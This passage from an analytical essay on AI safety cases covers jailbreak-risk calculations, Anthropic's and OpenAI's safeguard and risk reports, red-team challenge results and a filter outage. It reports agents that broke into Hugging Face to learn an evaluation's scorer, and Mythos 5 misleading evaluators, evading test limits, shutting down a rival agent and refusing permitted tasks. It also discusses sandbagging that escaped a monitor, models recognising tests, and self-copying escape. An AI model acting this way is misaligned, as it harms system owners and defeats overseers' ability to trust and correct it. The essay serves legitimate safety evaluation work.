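| Attempts are independent | One person shares a jailbreak, and everyone else's effort falls at once |
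| The assistant affects risk only through the time an attack takes | It encourages people who would not have tried, or makes an attack more damaging |
| Attackers make the same requests as they would to an unprotected model, in the same order | They switch to permitted questions |
| Attackers make a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from more | They collect many answers while a jailbreak works |

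Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of these assumptions are false but say a developer can make all of them conservative by choosing inputs that overstate the risk. This is easy for the number of attempts, which the developer can raise. It is harder for attackers who switch to permitted questions, because the red team's curves may contain no information about them.

### Updating the estimate after release

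A red team may have a few hundred members, but a public assistant can have millions of users, and any one of them can publish a jailbreak. The imaginary developer therefore releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold, and keeps the red team working after release. If the estimate is heading above the threshold, the developer corrects the deployment within one month by repairing the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is a real version of this continued red-teaming. It pays outsiders for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that work on almost any request, and lists continuous assessment of the safeguards among its aims.

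Clymer and colleagues checked whether a month is fast enough by simulating the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak that made every safeguard useless. With their example inputs, the risk took three months to exceed the threshold, because attackers still had to do the rest of the work. Both figures are illustrative, and the paper calls the choice of one month arbitrary. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak does not attract more attackers, which seems optimistic for one that makes the news. An attack that takes only a few days would allow no time to respond, and the paper leaves that case to future research.

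The finished safety case uses these pieces to support a top-level claim about risk. Much of the underlying evidence is expert judgement, including whether the requests represent real attacks and whether the model's assumptions and inputs are cautious. The red team provides the most direct measurements, but the conclusion depends just as much on expert judgement.

### A calculation with invented numbers

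A simpler version of the model, with invented numbers, shows how the inputs combine. It concerns a coding assistant and a type of cyberattack that is far more common than a biological attack. Suppose people make 1,000 attempts a year, of which 0.01% would succeed without the assistant and 0.1% would succeed with it if it had no safeguards. Let s be the share of attackers who defeat the safeguards, and assume the others do no better than they would without the assistant.

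expected successes a year = 1,000 × [(1 − s) × 0.0001 + s × 0.001]

| Situation | Expected successes a year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1 | 0 |
| 5% of attackers defeat the safeguards | 0.145 | 0.045 |
| 30% of attackers defeat the safeguards | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| No safeguards | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Without the assistant, a successful attack would occur on average once every ten years. With it, one would occur about every seven years if 5% of attackers got past the safeguards, and every two years and eight months if 30% did. A developer could truthfully report in both cases that its safeguards stop most attackers, so that claim alone doesn't show how much the assistant raises the risk.

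The next table starts from the 5% case and changes one input at a time, over a range that reflects how little a developer may know about that input.

| Input | Range | Added successes a year | Likely evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 100 to 10,000 | 0.0045 to 0.45 | Police and intelligence records, which miss people who gave up unnoticed |
| Share who defeat the safeguards | 1% to 30% | 0.009 to 0.27 | Red teaming, by people who may be more or less able than real attackers |
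| Success rate with an unsafeguarded assistant | 0.02% to 0.5% | 0.005 to 0.245 | Uplift trials on parts of an attack |
| Success rate without the assistant | 0.001% to 0.05% | 0.0495 to 0.025 | Very few past successes to count |

The number of attempts matters most here because it is the least certain. The success rate without the assistant has little effect on the added risk but a large effect on the total. The assistant adds one success in 10,000 years if the first three inputs are all at the low end, and about 15 every year if they are all at the high end.

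The formula also treats the attackers who defeat the safeguards as typical, but they may well be the most capable. If the 5% who get through would account for half of all successes, with or without the assistant, the expected number rises from 0.145 to 0.55 a year.

The biology company can use the same reasoning to work out how strong its safeguards must be. If there are ten attempts a year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success, an unsafeguarded assistant that multiplied that chance by ten would add 90 in a million to the yearly risk. The company's draft allows less than 3 in a million for prohibited requests, so fewer than one attacker in 30 may get through the safeguards. If the assistant only doubled the chance of success, it would add 10 in a million, and the company could let almost three attackers in ten through.

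### Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), released with Claude Opus 4, explains why the company thought its safeguards were strong enough for models that might help novices obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company required itself to identify the most likely ways AI could help with such weapons and to put significant obstacles in their path, but it did not set a numerical limit on risk. It measured harm against the tools attackers had in 2023, so later models do not raise the baseline.

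Anthropic expected an attacker to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so its main concern was a publicly known universal jailbreak that leaves the model's abilities largely intact. Its main defence is a pair of filters that check requests and answers as they pass. Anthropic also uses slower, more powerful programs to detect jailbreaks afterwards, has outside firms watch forums and black markets, and offers a bounty of up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak.

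The strongest evidence about how much effort it takes to get past the filters came from a public challenge on an earlier version. Only four participants got answers to all eight questions about chemical weapons. Each spent at least an estimated 33 hours, and the mean was 50. The two published accounts differ on how many people tried. Anthropic says 339 people got past the first question, while HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* gives 339 as the total number of participants. HackerOne, which ran the challenge, also reports that only one of the four winning teams had a fully universal jailbreak, while another had a borderline one and two used several separate jailbreaks.

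Although fifty hours is a long time to spend on a chatbot, it is a small part of a weapons project that lasts months. The figure is reassuring mainly because so few people succeeded. But the calculation above shouldn't use 4 out of 339 as the share of attackers who get through. Some participants may have given up after an evening, and an attacker may be less skilled but far more determined, or may copy what a winner did.

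A jailbreak can also succeed but produce poor answers. Anthropic scored answers by how many important details they contained. On seven of the eight questions, answers from jailbreaks scored lower on average than answers from a model without safeguards, often by a third or more. Part of the gap arose because participants moved on once they reached the passing score.

Anthropic tested the same point with people in a small trial. It gave three groups of eight novices up to 16 hours to write a plan for obtaining an infectious virus. Experts gave significantly higher marks to the group with an unsafeguarded model. The group with a safeguarded model and a ready-made jailbreak did about as well as the group with only the internet, despite having an extra day. With groups this small, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks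 would help as little.

Anthropic planned to release smaller filters than the ones used in the challenge, and it wanted fewer false alarms from them, so they could have been weaker. To check, it ran both systems on attacks that had worked against an early version. The new filters blocked 98.3% of these attacks, and the older system, which had withstood thousands of hours of red teaming, blocked 93.1%. This result makes a serious loss of strength less likely, but only against attacks that somebody had already found.

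The report's other block rates show how hard such figures are to interpret. The new filters blocked 64.6% and 72.3% of two public sets of biology questions, and 100% of the material from an internal uplift trial. The lower rates don't necessarily mean the filters failed, because the public sets leave out the most dangerous questions.

Anthropic also tested how fast it could repair its safeguards. It split about 16,000 prompts from earlier red teaming in half, trained a new filter on variations of the first half and tested it on the second. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the filter took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, though putting it into service could take days. The new filter also raised the false alarm rate on one set of harmless but difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

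From all this, the company estimated that a highly effective public jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in five to ten. How much protection that gives depends on how many days of help an attacker needs. If a jailbreak works on 10% of days, and each day is independent of the others, an attacker who needs 30 days of help would wait about 300 days to get it, while one who needs a single day has a 96% chance of getting it within 30 days (1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 0.96).

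Anthropic acknowledges that it offers less protection against threats that need only a little guidance, which it considers less likely. Its confidence therefore depends on a judgement about how people build weapons, and red teaming cannot confirm that judgement.

### A jailbreak found in about six hours

In 2026, AISI experts tested the safeguards that OpenAI had placed on GPT-5.5's cyber abilities. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that they found a universal jailbreak that drew out prohibited content for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model used tools. Digital Today reported that finding the jailbreak took about six hours.

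AISI's six-hour result shows that GPT-5.5's safeguards, in the form AISI tested, could not hold off a skilled team for long. It does not show that Anthropic's safeguards, which lasted 33 hours, were five times as strong. The tests covered different subjects, and AISI's specialists may have been more skilled, or had better access, than the people who entered Anthropic's public challenge.

The harm from a jailbreak also depends on what it unlocks. In 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks alongside its Claude Fable 5 model. The scale scores each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could find it. The total score gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is several times as serious as the one below. Evaluators may raise the level if they think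 the score understates the danger, but they may not lower it.

Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before anyone knew of it would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

Anthropic blocks some harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones so that it catches more of the dangerous ones, and it widened this "safety margin" for Fable 5. Safeguard tests should therefore report how often the safeguards block harmless requests at the same setting used to test them against attackers. Otherwise, a company could test a strict filter and release a looser one.

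### Why OpenAI judged Astra safe to release

Because Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI could not argue that the model was unable to help a serious attacker. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to "sufficiently minimize" the risks of such a model during development and before release. That phrase contains no number, so outsiders cannot tell from it how much risk OpenAI was willing to accept. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

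OpenAI announced on 1 September that it believed Astra met this standard. It said that the model refuses prohibited cyber requests more reliably than its predecessor, that filters and later checks catch some of what gets through, and that a team is on call around the clock to deal with new jailbreaks. For accounts that look risky, the model refuses a wider range of requests and monitoring covers more than one conversation. OpenAI also checked that its safeguards still covered the jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, and ran new attacks with its latest automated red team. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at launch, cites both internal and external jailbreak testing to support the claim that Astra is significantly more robust.

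The other main ground was restricted access. OpenAI first offered the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them later through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive security work. In the calculation, refusals and filters lower the share of attackers who get through, while restricted access lowers the number who can reach the full capability. The effect of restricted access is easier to verify, because a company can count the people it has approved. It still has to consider stolen accounts and malicious approved users, and OpenAI's threat model includes compromised identities.

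These restrictions also affected legitimate users. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might flag legitimate activity as misuse, according to Axios. OpenAI also said it expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wants.

OpenAI ran its cyber jailbreak tests without the safeguards around the model, so the 91.5% refusal rate it reported covers only one of these layers. The whole system could do much better, but multiplying the layers' failure rates gives the system's failure rate only if their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose a filter would miss 5% of harmful answers if the model answered every attack in the test. If the filter's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, about 0.4% of the attacks would get past both (0.085 × 0.05 ≈ 0.004). If the same attacks tend to fool both, up to 5% would. Only a test of the complete system, against people trying to defeat all of it at once, can show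 which figure is closer.

OpenAI assesses cyber risk for whole operations, because an attacker can combine steps that are each permissible across several accounts and products. The catastrophic scenarios it considers are a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars. The card summarises a longer internal report and omits details that could help attackers. Omitting them is sensible, but it means the public has to take part of the argument on trust.

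For biology, OpenAI is less worried about a single answer that gets past one layer of safeguards, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help. Anthropic and Clymer et al. make a similar assumption, so evidence that a novice could succeed with a few good answers would weaken all three arguments. The assumption is also harder to defend in cybersecurity, where a criminal can use one working attack on common software against thousands of targets.

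### The objection that the numbers are false precision

Anthropic chose a qualitative standard for Opus 4 because it thought nobody could base a risk estimate on solid real-world statistics. This is a serious objection to uplift models. In the invented calculation, plausible inputs gave anything from one added success in 10,000 years to 15 a year, yet a hurried executive might remember only 0.045. A developer under commercial pressure could also adjust the inputs until the result fell below the limit, and the equations would make that result look more scientific than the judgement behind it.

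Clymer and colleagues largely concede the point about precision. They call theirs a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs and advise caution wherever a safety case is sensitive to the model's details. Choosing cautious values for every input only partly helps, because constant false alarms burden the developer and may lead people to stop taking the model seriously. Clymer and colleagues still think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none.

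The best reason to agree with them is that a developer who relies on a list of prohibited content makes the same assumptions without writing them down. The claim that 990 refusals make an assistant safe is reasonable only if few people attempt an attack, most give up when the model refuses, and those who persist gain little. Anthropic's qualitative argument also includes numbers, such as dozens of requests over weeks and a jailbreak available on one day in ten. Anyone who doubts an input to an uplift model can change it and see whether the decision changes.

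That defends the reasoning well, but not any single figure it produces. A developer would do better to publish a range and state which input would reverse its decision. The biology company could announce that, on its assumptions about attempts and uplift, it will withdraw the assistant from general release if more than one attacker in 30 could defeat the safeguards. Its red team does not have to measure that share exactly. If ordinary contractors get through within a day using methods anyone could copy, the company knows the share is too high.

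## Supporting claims about what an agent does on its own

The biology company's draft safety case covers only harm that starts with a person who wants to attack someone. An agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps) can also do harm when all its users mean well. Suppose the company plans a version of its assistant that can order materials and run experiments on laboratory robots. A student asks it to speed up a culture, and it switches off a safety alarm that keeps interrupting the robots. The student asked for nothing prohibited, so the agent had no reason to refuse the request.

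The company's existing claim excludes an assistant with these tools, so a new safety case would need the further claim that the agent will not cause serious harm that nobody asked for. Refusal rates provide almost no evidence for this claim, because such harm comes from the actions the agent takes to fulfil a permitted request.

### Intrusions that nobody ordered

During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being asked to. An investigation published in August by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do autonomously, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. OpenAI also reported that the models had become focused on solving the evaluation, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models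 grow more capable*.

The agents' assignment included attacking computers. A filter that looks for prohibited text cannot distinguish a legitimate attack on a practice machine from an intrusion into Hugging Face when both use the same command.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during evaluations. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given Claude access to the real internet. A model that attacks a real system knowingly is more worrying than one that mistakenly believes the system is simulated. The system's owner suffers the same intrusion either way, so a claim about unrequested harm has to cover both cases.

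*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues) describes other examples from simulations, in which frontier models sabotaged code and assisted fraud while working as agents. Because researchers designed the scenarios, these cases show that models can behave this way but not how often they do in ordinary work.

### How Anthropic divides the risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues in eight numbered claims that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. The argument covers Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased model that Anthropic uses internally and considers slightly more capable overall.

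Anthropic's conclusion is about misalignment. Anthropic calls a computation inside the model misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's written principles for Claude. This definition excludes honest mistakes, so the conclusion is narrower than the one the biology company needs, because an agent that misunderstood the purpose of an alarm could still kill someone.

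Anthropic considers eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. A model might do poor work on safety research or sabotage it, hide flaws in code that a later model could exploit, or corrupt that model's training data. It might copy itself to outside computers or keep running unnoticed inside Anthropic. It might also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

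For these pathways, Anthropic divides misalignment into known and unknown kinds. It then divides the severe unknown kinds into pervasive misalignment, which would appear across many situations, and context-dependent misalignment, which would appear in so few that testers could miss it. The risk is a sum over the resulting three kinds:

risk = sum of (probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent)

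| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm if it exists | Share that safeguards fail to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has observed it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | Not rated | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low when combined with harm (Claim 4) | Low when combined with probability (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

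Claim 7 is that the eight pathways are sufficient, and Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, is not in the formula, but it supports most of the ratings in the table.

### Why so much depends on Claim 1

A covert capability is an ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic uses to evaluate and restrain a model. If Anthropic searches for sabotage and finds none, that is good evidence that there was none when its models are bad at hiding sabotage, but weaker evidence when they are good at it, because the search would probably have found nothing either way.

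Anthropic's evidence for Claim 1 comes mainly from tests of the skills a secretive model would need. Its models did badly at reasoning without writing the steps down, at leaving relevant facts out of their written reasoning, at disguising their actions and at choosing when to misbehave. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now but points out that all this evidence comes from evaluations. A model with strong covert capabilities might recognise the evaluations and hide its skill. OpenAI's sandbagging experiment with Astra also gives some reason for doubt, since the monitor missed most of the covert underperformance.

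According to thezvi, Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. An invented calculation shows how much that matters. Suppose that, if Claim 1 is true, unknown pervasive misalignment has a 1% chance of existing and safeguards would fail to stop it 30% of the time, which gives a 0.3% chance of an unstopped problem. If Claim 1 is false, past searches were less informative and present monitoring is weaker, so both numbers rise, say to 10% and 90%. The chance is then 9%. A reviewer who gives Claim 1 a 90% chance of being true should calculate:

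0.9 × 0.3% + 0.1 × 9% ≈ 1.2%

More than three-quarters of that risk comes from the 10% chance that Claim 1 is false. If the reviewer raises that chance to 20%, the total rises to about 2%, even though nobody has found a misaligned model. A developer that multiplied its best estimates for each factor would get 0.3% and miss most of the risk.

### The misbehaviour Anthropic has seen

Claim 2 concerns known misalignment, and Anthropic reports a good deal of it. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, a Japanese trade-press article on the Risk Report, gives examples from controlled tests. Mythos 5 misled users and evaluators about the quality of its work and tried to get around the limits of its test environment. When several Claude agents competed for resources in a shared workspace, Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent. It also refused some permitted tasks because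 it judged them harmful.

Anthropic argues that the expected harm is low because the models misbehave to complete the task in front of them and show no sign of pursuing a hidden aim across many tasks. That makes deliberate, long-term sabotage less likely, but it is less reassuring when a single task involves dangerous tools. The Hugging Face agents also seem to have been trying to do well on an assigned task. A laboratory agent too focused on finishing an experiment could disable an alarm without any hidden aim.

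Anthropic cautions that deliberately poor work is hard to detect and that, when it published the report, it had not reviewed the transcripts of an incident in which Mythos 5 misbehaved during AISI's cyber testing.

### The misbehaviour nobody has seen

Claim 3, that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, rests on four lines of evidence. Anthropic considers such misalignment "unlikely" based on experience with its earlier models. It considers it "somewhat unlikely" based on experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave, because the resulting behaviour was not subtle and Anthropic would expect to notice it. It also reaches "somewhat unlikely" from examining how it trained Mythos 5 and Model 2, and "unlikely" from its alignment assessment, a set of tests and reviews of how the models behave.

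No single line of evidence supports "very unlikely", so the conclusion depends on combining several. Combined evidence can add up to a stronger case when it is independent, but these lines are only partly independent. Earlier models look reassuring partly because of Anthropic's tests, which used similar methods, and both those tests and the new assessment assume that a misaligned model would show detectable signs of misalignment. If Claim 1 is false, several lines of evidence weaken together. The Hugging Face incident also made Anthropic less confident in what it had inferred from its experiments with deliberately misaligned models.

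For context-dependent misalignment, Anthropic has similar evidence but less confidence, since a fault that appears only in rare situations may never appear in a test. Claim 4 therefore also relies on the difficulty of causing a catastrophe. A model would have to take many steps correctly without anyone stopping it, and Anthropic believes its current models are not capable enough to do so. This part is an inability argument and will weaken as the models improve.

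According to thezvi, misalignment that appears only in certain contexts may be no less dangerous than misalignment that appears everywhere. A model might misbehave only when it is confident that nobody is testing it, or when it could gain a lot by doing so. Such a model could behave well in every evaluation and still misbehave when the stakes are highest.

### Whether anyone would notice in time

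Claim 5 is that Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment. For harm that staff can reverse, the argument is that a model would probably have to make many attempts, many of them would happen where Anthropic monitors, the monitoring would catch at least one, and staff would then act.

Repeated attempts make a monitor much more likely to catch at least one if its chances of catching each are independent. A monitor with a 20% chance of catching each attempt has an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten (1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89). If all ten happen in a system that nobody monitors, or use the same trick to evade the monitor, the extra attempts may not improve detection at all.

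Anthropic's search for intrusions partly tests its ability to notice them. Its first scan covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts in which the agent had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while gathering material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further case as serious.

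An intrusion into another organisation's systems therefore went unnoticed for about seven months. thezvi cites the three earlier incidents as a reason to doubt that Anthropic would notice worse behaviour, and adds that Anthropic looked for them only after the events at OpenAI. The doubt is fair, although the incidents happened during evaluations that Anthropic believed had no internet access, and the company may watch its internal work more closely. The larger scan is stronger evidence, but it relied on Claude to recognise Claude's misconduct.

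Monitoring after the fact also helps less when staff cannot reverse the harm. If a model copied itself to outside computers, finding the transcript a week later would not bring the copy back. Anthropic argues that it would probably detect and contain such an escape. thezvi is unconvinced and sees no reason to assume that an escape by Model 2 would do little damage.

Anthropic is less confident about stopping pervasive misalignment, claiming only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe (Claim 6). Even that may be too optimistic, since any fault that spans many situations and is still unknown has already escaped detection. The low rating for pervasive misalignment therefore depends almost entirely on Claim 3.

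### Harm outside the eight pathways

The biology company defined its three routes so that they covered every way of getting help. Anthropic's eight pathways are specific enough to investigate one by one, but nothing guarantees that they are complete. Anthropic's main support for Claim 7 is that its staff thought hard about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe and found these pathways.

thezvi objects that a developer who lists eight dangers and prepares for each one learns little about how it would handle a ninth. A fairer test would use dangers that the people who designed the safeguards had not seen. He also argues that the Hugging Face incident mostly involved harm that was incidental to what the agents were trying to do, including damage to OpenAI's training process, while Anthropic's pathways mostly describe intentional sabotage.

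For Claim 8, Anthropic argues that it would be hard for a person to plant a dangerous hidden behaviour in a model undetected, and that few people would have a motive to cause a catastrophe. The argument is plausible for a selfish employee but weaker for a hostile government, which might want a less destructive kind of control over the model. thezvi points out that a "low" rating for this risk rules out a "very low" total, since the total risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts.

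### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic first tried this kind of argument in a 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of misaligned actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Most of the evidence predates the main draft, which Anthropic finished on 20 August 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that the pilot also extended its conclusion to future models within a defined scope. The August 2026 report, by contrast, assesses only existing models.

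Anthropic changed its argument as well as the rating. The February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) began with reasons to expect good behaviour, such as experience with earlier models and the incentives in training, and then turned to the alignment assessment. In August, Anthropic moved those expectations into Claim 3 and put covert capabilities first. The new order makes it easier to see which assumption the rest of the case depends on.

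The risk rating was still "very low" in February. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview the same rating but said the risk was higher than for previous models and that it would have to reduce risks faster to keep them low. On 24 July, the Claude Opus 5 system card still described Claude Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk. Three weeks later, the Risk Report rated the overall risk "low", one step higher.

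ITmedia attributes the higher rating to the models' behaviour in tests. In a later system card, Anthropic attributed it to increased uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The Risk Report's claims still implied a very low risk from the eight pathways, and Anthropic chose the higher rating as a precaution. That is a reasonable response, because the incidents showed that developers could be wrong about what their agents were doing, and most of the eight claims depend on developers being right about that. The incidents did not show that a model was pursuing a secret plan.

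Without a number or a range, an outsider cannot tell whether a "low" risk is twice as high as a "very low" one or a hundred times as high. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. A heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarises METR as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low.

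### Would a deceptive model look any different?

Developers publish much of their evidence about behaviour in system cards. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist has objected that testing a deceptive model might have led to much the same card. The objection concerns how much a reassuring card should change a reader's mind, and a reader can accept it without believing that the model is deceptive.

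Suppose a well-behaved model has a 90% chance of producing a reassuring card, while a deceptive model that is bad at hiding might have a 10% chance. A reader who started at even odds would be 90% confident that the model was well behaved after seeing a reassuring card. If a deceptive model could recognise tests and behave well during them, its chance might be 85%, and the same card would leave the reader 51% confident. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the value of an alignment assessment depends on Claim 1.

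Anthropic replies that it has stress-tested its assessment, that models recognising tests only partly undermines the results, and that a long assessment gives a misaligned model many chances to reveal itself. It also argues that training is unlikely to have fitted the models to the assessment. These are good reasons to give the card some weight. However, the reply should be judged by how often a dangerously misaligned model would recognise tests, rather than by the average rate across models, and thezvi expects such a model to recognise them much more often.

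Training can also make the written reasoning less trustworthy. If a grader sees that reasoning and penalises suspicious passages, the model may learn to leave them out while still behaving badly. According to thezvi, Anthropic disclosed in the Risk Report that it had exposed its models' reasoning to this kind of pressure "quite a lot". Claude's review of the risk assessment, which Anthropic included in the report, also warned that training might have fitted the models to what Anthropic measures. This criticism is useful, but a favourable verdict from Claude would have been weak evidence, since Claude's honesty is part of what the report has to establish.

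Anthropic concedes much of the objection by listing four limitations. Models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and they may recognise tests more often than it believes. Capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow, which would make experience with earlier models a poor guide. Some context-dependent misalignment may also be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. According to Kumari, Anthropic also concedes that models may understand its monitoring better than its researchers think, and could therefore exploit the gaps.

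More realistic tests would help, but Anthropic admits that its methods for measuring whether a model recognizes a test are imperfect. A developer can partly answer the objection by training several models to deceive, mixing them with ordinary models, and asking evaluators to identify the deceptive ones without knowing which they are. If the evaluators catch nine in ten of the deceptive models, the developer has an estimate of the 10% figure above. That estimate may be too optimistic, because a model that learned to deceive by accident might be harder to catch than one that researchers trained to deceive.

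### Reviewing an agent before release

OpenAI changed its procedures after the Hugging Face incident. Its September 2026 guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, a training stage that matters for agents because it can reward a model for cheating. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI wants developers to penalise models that exploit their test environments, to hide the models' written reasoning from automated graders, and to store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them.

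Under the guidelines, several senior managers should also review the safety case, and each should be able to veto the training run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Safety cases and incidents should count in managers' performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, the run should pause automatically. These rules make it harder for a team to ignore a warning, but they do not specify how much evidence a safety case must contain.

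In November, OpenAI described reviews that a model must pass before moving from research to employee use, and then to public use. During research, when OpenAI knows least about how a model will behave, it relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. As a model gains access to more tools and people, OpenAI relies more on evidence that the model behaves as intended. The biology company could follow the same order by first running its agent in a mock laboratory, then letting its own staff use it under supervision.

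Such evidence can change a release decision, as it did for GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release the model publicly in October 2026. In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In its November account, OpenAI cites Astra as an example of holding back a model when the company needs more time to meet its safety standards.

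A refusal test could easily have missed GPT-6.1 Astra's overstepping. OpenAI's decision not to release the model makes its safety claims about later releases somewhat more credible, because it shows that a test result can stop a release. But outsiders don't know how often Astra overstepped or what rate OpenAI would have accepted, so they can't tell how close a released model came to being held back.

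The biology company can set its limit before it sees any results. It could give the agent 300 tasks in the mock laboratory, each with a shortcut that breaks a rule the user has set, and agree not to release the agent if it takes even one dangerous shortcut. If it took none, the 95% upper bound on its rate of dangerous shortcuts would still be about 1%. If customers gave the agent 1,000 similar tasks a day, that could mean up to ten dangerous shortcuts daily, so the company would also need to limit the robots physically in ways the agent cannot switch off.

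## Keeping the claim true after release

The biology company's claim covers twelve months, but its tests apply to the September version of the assistant in the set-up the testers used. The claim stays true only if people keep using that version with the same safeguards and attackers are no more capable than the company assumed.

Clymer and colleagues' example safety case covers part of this with a separate sub-claim that the developer will maintain or improve the safeguards for as long as the assistant is available. They support it with the developer's procedural commitments and a judgement that nobody outside the company is likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove the safeguards. Neither rules out the developer switching off a safeguard by mistake.

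The table lists changes that could put the biology company's case out of date.

| Change after release | What it undermines | Signal that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The company updates the model | The sub-claims that ordinary laboratory help, and answers that get past the safeguards, stay within their limits | Higher scores on capability tests, or more failures on the old refusal test |
| The assistant gets new tools or permissions | The condition that it cannot order materials or operate equipment | A permission in the live system that the safety case does not list |
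| Different people start using it | The sub-claim that the company has not underestimated attackers' numbers or skill | A jump in sign-ups, failed identity checks or advanced questions about pathogens |
| A new jailbreak spreads | The sub-claim that the model refuses people who reword requests or share prompts | A working prompt on a forum, or a red team that succeeds much faster than before |
| A safeguard stops covering some traffic | The sub-claim that the filter and account reviews stop most harmful answers | More answers sent to users than answers scored by the filter |

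A safety argument that was sound when the developer made it can stop holding after a model update. According to myportal.gr's *Η Anthropic απέτρεψε απόπειρα χρήσης της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026), Anthropic said that older models such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been far below the level needed to help with dangerous biological research. Their safeguards were therefore looser and aimed mainly at novices trying to copy known weapons. Anthropic said it could not give the same assurance about its current models.

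A change in users is harder to detect, because people can lie about who they are. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* describes users who got around Anthropic's regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. The biology company's sign-up records could look the same even if the people behind the accounts changed.

### Eleven months without biology filters

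In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not been running on part of its traffic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these filters, until April 2026. It affected all traffic from the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations, and they generated about 133 million exchanges.

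The cause was a setting attached to requests that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so material that should have raised an alert "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". Staff who watched the alerts would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

In a description of its safeguards, Anthropic wrote that it manually vetted users who had access without its filters, checking whether their organisation was legitimate, whether they complied with its policies and how they protected information. But outside vendors had vetted the contractors. The Next Web reports that many of those vendors' checks could not have kept out even attackers with only a basic technical background, the group that Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns. Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job with a vendor, for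 instance as a red-teamer.

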